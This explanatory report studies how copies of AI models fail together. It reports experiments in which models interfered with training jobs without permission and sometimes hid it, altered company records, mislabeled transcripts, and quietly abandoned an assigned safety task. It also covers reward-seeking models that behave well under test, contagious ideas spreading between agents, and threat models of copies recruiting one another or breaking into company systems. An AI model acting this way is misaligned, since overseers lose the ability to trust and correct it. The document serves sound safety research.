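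Graders affect width too. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) contrasts human judgment with a *sandbox*, an enclosed test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task. People might approve of finishing a task in most situations but not when it means deleting someone's backups. The sandbox rewards finishing in every situation, so training there doesn't teach the agent these exceptions.

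### Does varied training help or hurt?

Older research seems to suggest the opposite. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studied agents that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one video game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agents learned to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran straight past it. More varied training reduced the problem because it let agents learn to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

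Varied training can remove many narrow faults and still favor a broad one. Moving the coin around makes "run to the end" a poor strategy, but "do whatever scores points" works wherever the coin is. No amount of variety separates reward-seeking from the intended behavior as long as the grader rewards both equally. To separate them, a developer would need environments where the two lead to different actions, and a grader good enough to tell them apart.

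There is less evidence about real language models. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as its users, wanted something else. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. The effect may require more training than Olmo received, or more varied training, or it may be specific to o3. The prediction is about the number of environments, and neither experiment varied that number while holding everything else fixed. The prediction is plausible but not yet established.

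### Wide triggers are easier to find

A wide trigger can set off more copies than a narrow one, but tests are also more likely to reveal it. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 test scenarios, chosen at random from real use, before releasing a model that will handle a million sessions a day. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the developer notices and fixes every trigger that comes up in testing. If a trigger appears in a share w of contexts, the chance that none of n test scenarios contains it is (1 − w)ⁿ.

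| Share of contexts with the trigger | Chance that 1,000 scenarios all miss it | Sessions a day that would meet it | Average daily sessions meeting it, allowing for the chance of a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 | 368 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 | 10 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. It is largest for triggers of medium width, present in about one context in n, because they are rare enough for the tests to miss fairly often and common enough to affect many sessions. With 10,000 scenarios instead of 1,000, the worst width would be one in 10,000, and the average number of sessions affected at that width would fall to about 37 a day.

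Safety researchers make a similar distinction between *pervasive misalignment*, which appears in a wide range of contexts, and *context-dependent misalignment*, which appears only under narrow conditions. A developer is much more likely to catch pervasive misalignment before release, even though it sounds worse.

Misbehavior that appears across many inputs is easier to catch only if the tests measure it. GPT-4o was sycophantic across a wide range of conversations, and OpenAI still missed it. Reward-seeking could be even harder to catch, because a model that seeks high scores has a reason to behave well whenever it detects a test. The trigger for its misbehavior might be present in most of its real work but in almost none of its tests.

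The table's figures also depend on a trigger turning up at a steady rate. If a trigger is present in one in 100,000 of a year's sessions, and all those sessions come at once, it will be present in every session for about five minutes. Tests drawn from ordinary use would almost certainly miss it, yet it would reach the whole fleet. San Francisco's power cut was a trigger of this kind, rare over the year but present across much of the city while it lasted. Central updates can be worse, because tests on the old version may contain no example of the new fault.

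### What keeps copies apart

Copies usually do different work for different users, which makes them less likely to fail together. For example, a trigger in one customer's files seldom reaches another customer's copy.

Copies also build up different histories. Two agents may begin with the same task, but one may find an honest solution before reaching the point where the other might cheat. Some products store information from past conversations. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Two people asking the same question on the same day could therefore get different amounts of flattery.

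These differences help only if they affect whether the trigger is present or how strongly the model responds to it. In April 2025, ChatGPT's users differed in almost every way, but they were all talking to the updated model.

When many copies meet the same trigger, sampling determines which of them misbehave but adds little uncertainty to the total. If the trigger makes each copy misbehave 5% of the time and 10,000 copies meet it together, about 500 will misbehave, and the total will seldom be below 450 or above 550. To reduce the number of failures, a developer would have to lower the 5% rate or keep some of the copies away from the trigger.

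Copies are nearly independent when triggers are scattered through their work, like the impossible tasks in the earlier cheating example. The model and its instructions also have to stay the same, and the copies must not all depend on a limited resource, like Waymo's staff. Under these conditions, sharing some context does little harm if the groups that share it are small.

Copies in a large fleet are unlikely to fail completely independently. Suppose the misbehavior rate varies by about 5% from day to day, perhaps because people bring more work problems on weekdays. This multiplies the variance of the daily count by about 1 + 0.0025μ, where μ is the average number of incidents a day. At 200 incidents a day, the variance is 1.5 times what independence would give, and at 20,000 it is 51 times. Even at 20,000, though, most days would bring between 18,000 and 22,000 incidents, which a team prepared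 for 20,000 could probably manage. The copies are therefore nearly independent for planning purposes, even though a statistical test would easily detect the dependence.

The conditions can also stop holding overnight. The distribution of GPT-4o's failures on Wednesday, April 23, 2025, was a poor guide to their distribution that weekend. A developer who relies on copies being nearly independent has to recheck that independence after each update to the model, its instructions or its tools.

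## How strongly do copies fail on the same inputs in experiments?

Most experiments on shared failure concern ordinary mistakes, such as bugs in code or wrong answers to exam questions. Researchers have much less data on copies of one model misbehaving together. The studies of mistakes are still useful because they help separate the effect of the input from the effect of chance.

### Programs written by people

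The classic experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), predates language models and tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In it, 27 students at two American universities received the same specification for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a program that had already been through several million tests.

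Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Three or more failed together on 704 inputs, when fewer than one would be expected under independence. Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

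Some of the students made the same mistakes. For example, a test for whether three points lie on a straight line has to allow for an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero, and more than one student forgot this. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake doesn't always lead to shared failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail.

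The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other tasks. Some supporters of writing several versions of a program criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that some of this criticism misstated what the experiment had involved. The experiment's result fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for everyone. Copies of one language model have much more in common than the 27 students who wrote the programs.

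### Programs written by language models

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of instruction. They collected five samples for each combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed a few basic tests, then looked at which further tests the remaining faulty programs failed.

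The similarity score is based on the difference between the number of tests that two programs both fail and the number expected if each program's failures were scattered at random among the tests. This difference is divided by the standard deviation. A score of 0 means the programs share as many failures as expected by chance. If there are ten tests and each program fails three, they would share 0.9 failures on average by chance, so sharing two gives a score of about 1.6, and sharing all three gives 3.

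The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average was 3.39.

Those two averages differ partly because each problem has more edge cases than ordinary tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum score, which is 3 with ten ordinary tests per problem and roughly 4.4 with about 21 edge cases. Dividing each average by its maximum gives the standard correlation between two programs' failures, which is about 0.68 for ordinary tests and 0.77 for edge cases. Failures are therefore more alike on edge cases, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

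Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models on ordinary tests, and 0.78 higher on edge cases. Instruction style made almost no difference. A company that gives each copy a differently worded prompt may therefore gain little, at least in coding.

The researchers also had programs vote in groups of five. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time on average, and the majority vote was correct 91% of the time. Groups that included different models achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if programs failed independently, while groups from one model achieved only 24%. However, the most reliable pairing of models reached 97%, slightly below the 98% that its stronger member, GPT-OSS, achieved alone.

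Counting failed tests can also hide a common cause. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that 34 programs for one problem had failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because of the same mistake.

These scores compare programs already known to be faulty, so they don't show how likely one copy is to fail once another has. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports a more direct figure from an experiment with 18,000 tasks. One agent began each task and then handed it to another. When both agents were copies of the same small model, Mistral Small, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which at least one did. If the two failed equally often, then when one copy failed, there was about a 95% chance that the other did too. The correlation was 0.916.

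Some of that association may have come from the second agent inheriting mistakes, since it took over from the first. But the association fell significantly when the two agents used different models, so sharing a model probably contributed. When the models differed, whether they came from the same company made no detectable difference.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in two preprints from the same year and found substantial shared failure. It also points out that two organizations can meet the usual standards of independence, with separate staff, management and money, and still share blind spots because they license the same model.

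### How much is the input and how much is chance?

The formulas for shared contexts assume that outcomes are independent once the context is known. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) tested this assumption with eight AI classifiers, each run 100 times on the same 20 prompts from a public safety dataset. The correlation between two classifiers' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 within a single prompt, but reached 0.69 across all the prompts together. The answers departed significantly from independence on only one of the 20 prompts, about what chance would produce.

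This is good evidence for the assumption, but it comes from a small number of prompts and a task with short answers. The size of ρ will still vary with the kind of work.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that talk to people, separated the variation in performance between scenarios from the variation between repeated trials of the same scenario. Differences between scenarios accounted for 27% to 31% of the variation in task completion, depending on the model. On all nine measures in the study, performance varied more between repeated trials than between scenarios. The task completion result corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, much lower than the 0.916 for the Mistral copies, perhaps because a spoken conversation has more chances to go differently. That ρ would still keep the effective number of instances below four, however many copies ran the same scenario.

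### The same weights or the same training?

Copies of a model might fail alike because they share the same weights, or because any model trained the same way would have similar faults. The difference matters to a developer who hopes to make a fleet more varied by retraining its model.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied this with 150 small models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. (A *jailbreak* is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it should refuse.) Each model first learned from a very large body of text (*pretraining*), then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests (*post-training*). The researchers used 25 collections of pretraining text, which they call data recipes. They took three separate pretraining runs for each recipe and post-trained each resulting base model twice.

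Every model answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each. The researchers recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then calculated how closely these rates matched between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt.

What they call "twins" are two models that grew from one pretraining run and differ only in the order of the examples in post-training.

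| What the two models share | Correlation between their failure rates |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run ("twins") | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe and random seed, but separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

Twins are not exact copies, since post-training leaves them with slightly different weights. For exact copies, this correlation would be 1.

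The 0.844 is the most surprising figure, because models trained from the same *random seed* were only a little more alike than models trained from different seeds. The seed fixes a model's starting weights and the order in which it sees its training data, but graphics processors can add numbers in slightly different orders, and the resulting rounding differences grow during training. The prompts a model fails on therefore depend heavily on the particular weights from one training run, rather than on the data or the method.

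Even the unrelated models have a similarity of 0.779, but much of this comes from the prompts, because nearly every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and gives in to the most effective jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues corrected for this effect on a subset of the prompts, the gap between twins and models that shared only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed overall. It accounted for 49% of the variation in the average failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of post-training examples for the remaining 19%. Training again on the same data could produce a model that has a similar overall failure rate but fails on somewhat different inputs.

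That would take a lot of compute. Each of the study's pretraining runs took about 745 hours of processor time, compared with about 30 for post-training one model. Reordering the post-training examples takes much less compute but hardly changes which prompts cause trouble. At least for refusals, variants made this way would have an ε near zero in the earlier calculation about deploying several variants of a base model. Larger changes in post-training might produce more variety, but comparing the twins doesn't test that.

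The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, with at most a billion weights. The researchers used another AI to identify refusals, and it missed many. If it made the same errors on twins' similar answers, it could have exaggerated their resemblance. When two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, twins were still more alike, by 0.156 compared with 0.203 under the AI's labels.

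### Would models from different companies fail separately?

Buying a second model from another company is much easier than training one. How much a purchased model helps may depend on how capable the two models are.

Ross and colleagues found that more capable trading models acted more alike. They compared 21 pairs of models, again looking only at trading that price gaps didn't explain. Capability and a shared developer together accounted for 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs in how alike the models acted, depending on how the researchers measured capability. Capability seems to account for nearly all of this, since having the same developer made no detectable difference. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

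In the coding study, by contrast, stronger models had fewer failures in common with other models, possibly because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones all made. The two studies measure different things, since an unexplained trade may be sensible but a failed test is always an error. It isn't clear whether different companies' models will fail more similarly as they improve.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will make the same mistakes. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them with a program similar to those that make zip files. Two answers that take up much less space compressed together than separately have patterns in common. The researchers then scrambled the characters and repeated the process to remove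 the similarity that comes only from an answer's length and its mix of characters.

Pairs of models that differed more on this compression measure chose the same wrong answer less often in all ten benchmarks. The average correlation was modest, at −0.216 after controlling for capability and for how similar the answers were in meaning. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the compression measure was held fixed. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to choose teams of five models, a majority vote gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than with equally capable teams. A developer who chooses models this way can therefore do somewhat better than choosing at random, but the models still share errors.

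Any mixture of models may also be vulnerable to misleading information that reaches all of them. Ross and colleagues tested such information in simulated markets where all the AI traders were copies of one model. With ordinary market commentary, every trade the copies made moved the price toward the true value. When every copy instead received comments claiming that the stock was worth 25% to 30% less than it appeared, only 42% to 68% of trades did so, depending on the model. In a market made up entirely of copies, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random.

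These were simple simulations with three runs per condition, and the commentary included an instruction to use the lower value. But in them, the same agreement between copies was useful when their information was good and harmful when it was bad. The error grew as copies made up more of the market, because they were all wrong in the same direction.

### From mistakes to misbehavior

Most of these results concern *errors of competence*, in which a model lacks the knowledge or skill to get something right. Misbehavior often doesn't come from a lack of skill. For example, an instance that fakes a test result could usually have reported that the test had failed.

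Correlation could be weaker for misbehavior than for mistakes. If a model lacks a fact, every copy lacks it, and sampling different words rarely corrects the mistake. With cheating, the model may be about equally likely to cheat or not, so random sampling could lead copies to act differently. But misbehavior may also be more concentrated in a few contexts, which would strengthen the correlation. We can't tell which effect is larger from a correlation measured on coding mistakes.

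Refusals of harmful requests seem to depend mainly on the prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts with several random seeds. With sampling randomness at zero, the decision to refuse or comply changed on 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. At a common higher setting, it changed on 12% to 24%. Models consistently refused most prompts, and a smaller group of borderline prompts accounted for most of the changes. Copies would therefore nearly always agree on most prompts and disagree by chance on a few.

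Copies working for different people rarely get identical prompts, so it also matters whether similar prompts lead to similar failures. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped this in *Manifold of Failure* by sorting prompts into a grid of 625 cells by two features of their wording. A search program made 15,000 attempts on each model, and the researchers recorded the most harmful response found in each cell the program reached.

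For Llama-3-8B, an older open model, 93.9% of the cells the search reached contained a clearly harmful response, and these cells formed an almost unbroken region. For GPT-OSS-20B the share was 64.3%, in scattered patches where a small change of wording could determine whether the response was harmful. For GPT-5-Mini the share was zero. Because the search kept only the worst response in each cell, these shares show how many cells can produce a failure, not how often they do. The results suggest that copies of a weak model can fail together even when their prompts differ.

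### How much misbehavior varies between scenarios

The most useful figures on misbehavior by agents come from Anthropic and its collaborators. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran many models through the same simulated scenarios several times. In one scenario, an AI research agent had objected to a planned experiment, and the researchers counted how often it secretly or openly interfered with the training job without permission. In another, the founder of a failing company wanted help hiding a suspicious payment, and the researchers counted how often the agent altered company records.

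In a third test, a model had to label transcripts in which another AI had refused an instruction. According to the prompt, the honest label would help train such refusals out of future models. The researchers counted how often the model gave the wrong label.

| Model | Interfered with the training job (20 runs) | Altered company records (20 runs) | Gave the wrong label (90 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
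| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25% | 5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 65% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | 30% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 40% | 100% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 55% | 85% | 14% |

The rates differ between scenarios by more than chance can explain. With 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6's true rate of interference could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%, but its true rate of altering records is probably below 16%. No model behaved best or worst in every scenario. DeepSeek V4 altered the records every time but seldom gave the wrong label, and Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite.

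Runs of the same scenario also differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training job in 19 of its 20 runs, hiding what it had done in 11 and telling the team in eight. These differences came partly from the model's own sampling and partly from another AI, which played the people in the scenario and could say different things each time. They are therefore a rough upper bound on how much the model's behavior would vary across identical contexts.

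A small change in the context can have a large effect on the error rate. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when one sentence in its context meant that honest labels would discourage refusals. When the researchers reversed that sentence, so that honest labels would encourage refusals, the rate dropped to 3.3%. If a company used the original sentence in a template for thousands of copies, they would all be unreliable graders, biased in the same direction.

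The 74.4% figure is an average over 18 transcripts, so it doesn't show how often two copies would agree on the same transcript. Opus 4.8 might mislabel each transcript about three-quarters of the time, in which case two copies would often disagree. Or it might almost always mislabel some transcripts and never mislabel others, in which case two copies would nearly always agree.

### What the searched scenarios leave open

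None of these rates estimates how often the models misbehave in real use. Lynch and colleagues warn that their search was "deliberately aimed at finding interesting failures" and that they tailored details to the models they were working on. For example, they developed the training-job scenario mainly with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked for a version that would have made it misbehave.

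Misbehavior can be hard to find without such a search. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated workplaces for a UK AI Security Institute study of 23 models. The first versions typically produced no misbehavior, so the researchers had to change them until some appeared. To avoid tuning the tests to one particular explanation, they judged each change on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and randomly chosen models.

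Järviniemi and colleagues then varied 12 features of the context and collected more than 600,000 samples. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with what people wanted, and telling it explicitly not to do things people would disapprove of. This confirms that context strongly affects misbehavior. But they report how much each feature changed the odds of misbehavior, not how much of the total variation came from context and how much from chance.

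*EVA-Bench* made that division for task completion, but no published study appears to have done so for misbehavior. Replaying a single incident many times, as the UK AI Security Institute has done, measures only the part due to chance. A full division would require several runs in each of many contexts from real use.

Mathematically, the most important unknown is h, the rate at which a model misbehaves when a rare trigger is present. If the model almost never misbehaves otherwise, ρ is approximately h for copies that share a context. In the earlier cheating example, h was 20% and ρ was 0.19. If there are several triggers, ρ is approximately the average of their rates, weighted by how many incidents each trigger causes.

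The experiments so far are consistent with either a high or a very low ρ. If scenarios like those in the table caused most of a model's incidents, ρ could easily be above 0.5. But researchers looking for striking failures are more likely to find contexts in which the model misbehaves often. A context in which it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has a 98% chance of producing no misbehavior in 20 runs. If such a context were common enough, it could still cause most of the incidents, and ρ would then be close to 0.001.

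## Can misbehavior pass from one copy to another?

Misbehavior in one copy can also cause misbehavior in another, which is called *spread*. Spread doesn't require a common trigger at the start. One copy may meet a rare trigger or make an unlucky random choice, and what it writes can then trigger misbehavior in the copies that read it.

### How one copy reaches another

Misbehavior can pass between copies most directly through messages. Agents that divide up a large job often write to each other to hand over tasks or report results. A message usually reaches only a few agents, all of them working at the time.

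Copies can also influence each other through a shared environment. An agent may leave a note in a shared notebook or change a piece of code, and other agents find it later while doing their own work. A copy that stopped running a week earlier can still influence others this way. The message board in the Hugging Face attack was one such channel, which the agents set up themselves inside software meant for something else.

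Some agents save notes for themselves and load them at the start of the next session. Misbehavior recorded in these notes can continue in later sessions. Public posts can spread it most widely, because copies working for unrelated customers may read them.

Anderson distinguishes "agent-agent spread" from "environment-agent spread", in which a feature of a shared environment leads many agents astray. It also matters who introduced that feature. A misleading file written by a person is a shared trigger, like the wrong map, and correcting it once solves the problem. If a copy wrote the file, the copies that read it may have written more files like it, so correcting the first one may not be enough.

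A developer can test whether a channel is spreading misbehavior by running the same task with and without it. If 100 copies with access to a shared notebook misbehave no more often than 100 copies without it, the notebook probably isn't the cause.

### When spread grows

Suppose each affected copy reaches c others, and a share s of those follow its example. Each affected copy then leads to c × s newly affected copies on average, so misbehavior grows if c × s is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

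If each affected copy reaches 10 others and 5% of those then misbehave too, each case leads to an average of cs = 0.5 new cases. The first case therefore leads on average to half a case, then a quarter, and so on, for an expected total of 1/(1 − cs) = 2 cases, including the first. There is no outbreak, but there are twice as many incidents as tests of isolated copies would predict. Spread can therefore raise the average number of incidents as well as cluster them.

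If 20% follow instead, cs is 2, so the number of new cases doubles at each step and reaches about 1,000 at the tenth. The chain still has about a 16% chance of dying out early because the first few copies influence no others. Growth also slows as unaffected copies become scarce. In a fleet of 10,000 copies that meet at random, an outbreak that takes hold would eventually affect about 80% of them.

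Only the product of c and s matters here. A notebook that 200 agents read also has a cs of 2 if 1% of them follow what they find in it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents could come to have more contact with each other than people have with each other or with agents. That would raise c even if each copy became no easier to influence.

The formula assumes that every contact has the same chance of success, which may be wrong. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' adoption of a belief follows an S-shaped curve, which is typical of ideas that need reinforcement from several sources. One affected copy might therefore persuade almost nobody while four together persuade most of those they reach, an effect that a test with pairs of agents would miss. The paper also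 found that removing an established belief was harder than preventing it, so reducing cs to just below 1 might not end an outbreak.

### An early demonstration with a million agents

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated an outbreak among agents that could view images and read text. Each agent had an album of recent images. The researchers put a specially altered image into some of the albums, and it made agents produce harmful text and pass the image to others.

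In every round, the simulation paired the agents at random, and one asked a question while the other answered. An agent carrying the image could pass it on only when asking, with probability β (beta). Each round, it also lost the image with probability γ (gamma), for example because newer images had pushed it out of the album. A carrier asks in half of all rounds and keeps the image for 1/γ rounds on average, so early in the outbreak it infects an average of β/(2γ) others. This number corresponds to cs in the previous example, and the infection grows if β is greater than 2γ.

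The share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, 75% of agents carry the image. If γ is instead 0.5, the image dies out. A defense therefore doesn't have to block every transmission, as long as agents recover quickly enough.

In the largest simulation, with a million agents, Gu and colleagues placed the image in 1,024 albums. Almost every agent was producing harmful text within 27 to 31 rounds. Early growth is exponential, so they calculated that, starting from a single carrier, infecting a billion agents would take only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In smaller simulations, 90% of agents were infected by about round 17 or 18 when albums held ten images, and by round 23 when they held two.

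The agents used models that are now very old, and their software saved incoming images automatically, so no agent had to be persuaded to keep the harmful one. For comparison, the researchers also tried written instructions to spread harmful content, which infected no agents.

### Ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt

More recent agents can influence one another with ordinary text. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. The researchers used an automated search to find versions that spread well, then tested those versions in two settings.

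The first was a team of six coding agents with a shared workspace. One agent began with instructions to promote an idea and could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if, at the end, its memory file clearly advocated the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini agents that adopted an idea stopped their coding work and often wrote scripts to preserve it, but they probed the cloud server that hosted them in only one of 20 trials. Far fewer agents adopted the ideas when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who then had to persuade the rest.

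The second setting tested whether an idea could survive a longer chain of agents. Two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, keeping only their files. Agents that had picked up the idea then met new agents. Each agent had an instruction file that it could edit and that the software loaded at the start of every session. The success of ideas that told agents to carry out a particular action depended heavily on where the agent had stored them.

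| Where the sending agent had the idea | New agent infected | Sender failed to pass it on | New agent didn't take it up | Meetings per agent needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% | More than 1.6 |
| Instruction file, copied from another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% | More than 1.8 |
| Some other file | 17% | 68% | 14% | More than 5.9 |

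The last column is 1 divided by the infection rate, since growth requires cs to be above 1. Most newly infected agents put the idea in their instruction file, so two or three meetings each would have been enough for the idea to spread exponentially. Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would make that growth much harder.

Some ideas also changed as they spread. In one chain, a message about AI rights gradually lost its position on rights but kept the instruction to continue the chain. A monitor looking for the original message could miss later versions that were still spreading.

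These results come from conditions that favored spread. The agents had little else to do, and the search had selected ideas that worked on the models being tested. Agents with coding tasks often forgot to pass the idea on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in the instruction file stopped the infection, even after the researchers searched for versions of the idea that could overcome the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the idea. Ideas also failed to spread by text alone in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas this way, but none was very successful.

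Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. Anderson suggests that these ideas may have been easy to stop partly because it is hard to simulate the ones that would emerge in real groups of agents. A developer also has to anticipate the problem before writing a warning about it. The warning covered ideas that openly ask agents to pass them on, but a copy could leave a bad example in a shared file without asking anyone to do anything.

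A fleet of identical copies is especially vulnerable if its model is susceptible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the action-based ideas completely, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. If half of a susceptible agent's contacts used a resistant model, s would halve and the agent would need twice as many meetings to keep the idea spreading.

### Influence that a reader might not notice

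*Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can pass on a preference without mentioning it. A language model may associate a particular animal with an apparently unrelated number, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Making the model favor that number can also make it favor the animal.

The researchers gave the first of six agents a strong preference for one of these numbers. Each agent then wrote to the next in a chain, and afterwards the researchers asked all six for their favorite animal. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

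On average, the first agent chose a lion 427 times as often as the same model normally would, and the sixth chose it 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number tended to change the answers. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the increase was about 20-fold for the first agent and twofold for the sixth. The sixth agent showed a statistically significant effect for only three of ten animals.

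The researchers also tested three agents' truthfulness with multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. They compared numbers that had made a single agent more truthful with numbers that had made it less truthful. The average difference in accuracy was 1 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. For comparison, an openly harmful instruction lowered accuracy from 78.7% to 63.4%.

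The influence weakened at each step, and its effect on truthfulness was small from the start. A conference listing of *Thought Virus* has a more modest subtitle, with "subliminal biases" replacing the earlier version's "viral misalignment". The results matter mainly because a monitor that searches messages for harmful content could miss this kind of influence. They are especially relevant to copies because the link between a number and an animal differs between models, so an agent running on a different model might pass on the number without acquiring the preference.

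Agents can also pick up bad habits from how others behave. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), three agents repeatedly played games that pit individual gain against cooperation. Agents with no assigned personality became more antisocial, especially if they had played against malicious opponents. This happened in competitive play even without a malicious opponent, so some of the change may have come from the game itself rather than from contagion. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made the problem worse, so a warning that worked against self-spreading ideas may not work against other kinds of influence.

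### Grok calls itself MechaHitler

In July 2025, copies of Grok may have picked up extremist behavior from one another as well as from material they all read. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok replies publicly to users who mention it, so many separate copies were writing posts that later copies could read.

xAI apologized on July 12 and blamed an update to the software around the model rather than the model itself. For 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok too easily influenced by users' posts, including extremist ones. Its instructions told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI removed the code. On this account, the copies failed together because a central change had affected them all and they were reading similar material.

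Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* treats the episode as an example of spread, in which an accidental character trait passed from one instance to others through the internet. Both explanations could be right. The update may have made every copy easier to influence, raising s, while Grok's own posts gave later copies something to imitate.

To separate the two effects, an investigator would need to know which instances had read Grok's earlier posts before using the name. Neither account includes this information. The new name is better evidence of spread than the extremism is, because copies responding separately to extremist users would be unlikely to keep choosing the same unusual name. But the copies could also have picked up the name from users, who were quoting and discussing it.

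### Refusals in a shared notebook

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a subtler case. The company had asked Claude agents to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, for use in a controlled safety experiment. One agent gave up on this goal and refined existing techniques instead. Later agents read about its work in a shared notebook and did the same, until several had abandoned the task.

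The automated scores looked normal throughout. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, Zvi points out that Anthropic discovered the refusals only three days later, when someone reviewed the notebook by hand. He has some sympathy for the agents, since methods for making models misaligned could do harm, but thinks they should have refused openly.

Many other agents could read each agent's decision in the shared notebook, including agents that started later. But all the agents were copies of Claude, with the same training and probably similar qualms about the task, so some of them might have refused without reading the notebook. Running the experiment again with separate notebooks would show how much the shared one contributed to the refusals.

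### Could spread make a whole fleet misaligned?

Redwood Research argues that spread during use is the most plausible near-term route to what it calls consistent adversarial misalignment, in which a model's copies work against their developer across many contexts. Almost all copies might behave well, while a few adopt ambitious goals of their own when given unusually ambitious tasks. Pre-release tests could miss something so rare. A copy with a long-term goal would have a reason to recruit others, because the goal would be easier to achieve with more copies working toward it.

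A misbehaving copy might recruit others through shared code or online posts. A more capable copy could break into the company's systems and change other copies' instructions, their memory files or the software that runs the model. This route may require less skill than *deceptive alignment*, in which a model hides its goals throughout training and testing. With this route, the goals may not exist until the model is in use, in which case earlier tests could not detect them. Redwood Research considers the danger quite unlikely with current models because they are too unreliable and too poor at long-term planning, but expects it to grow.

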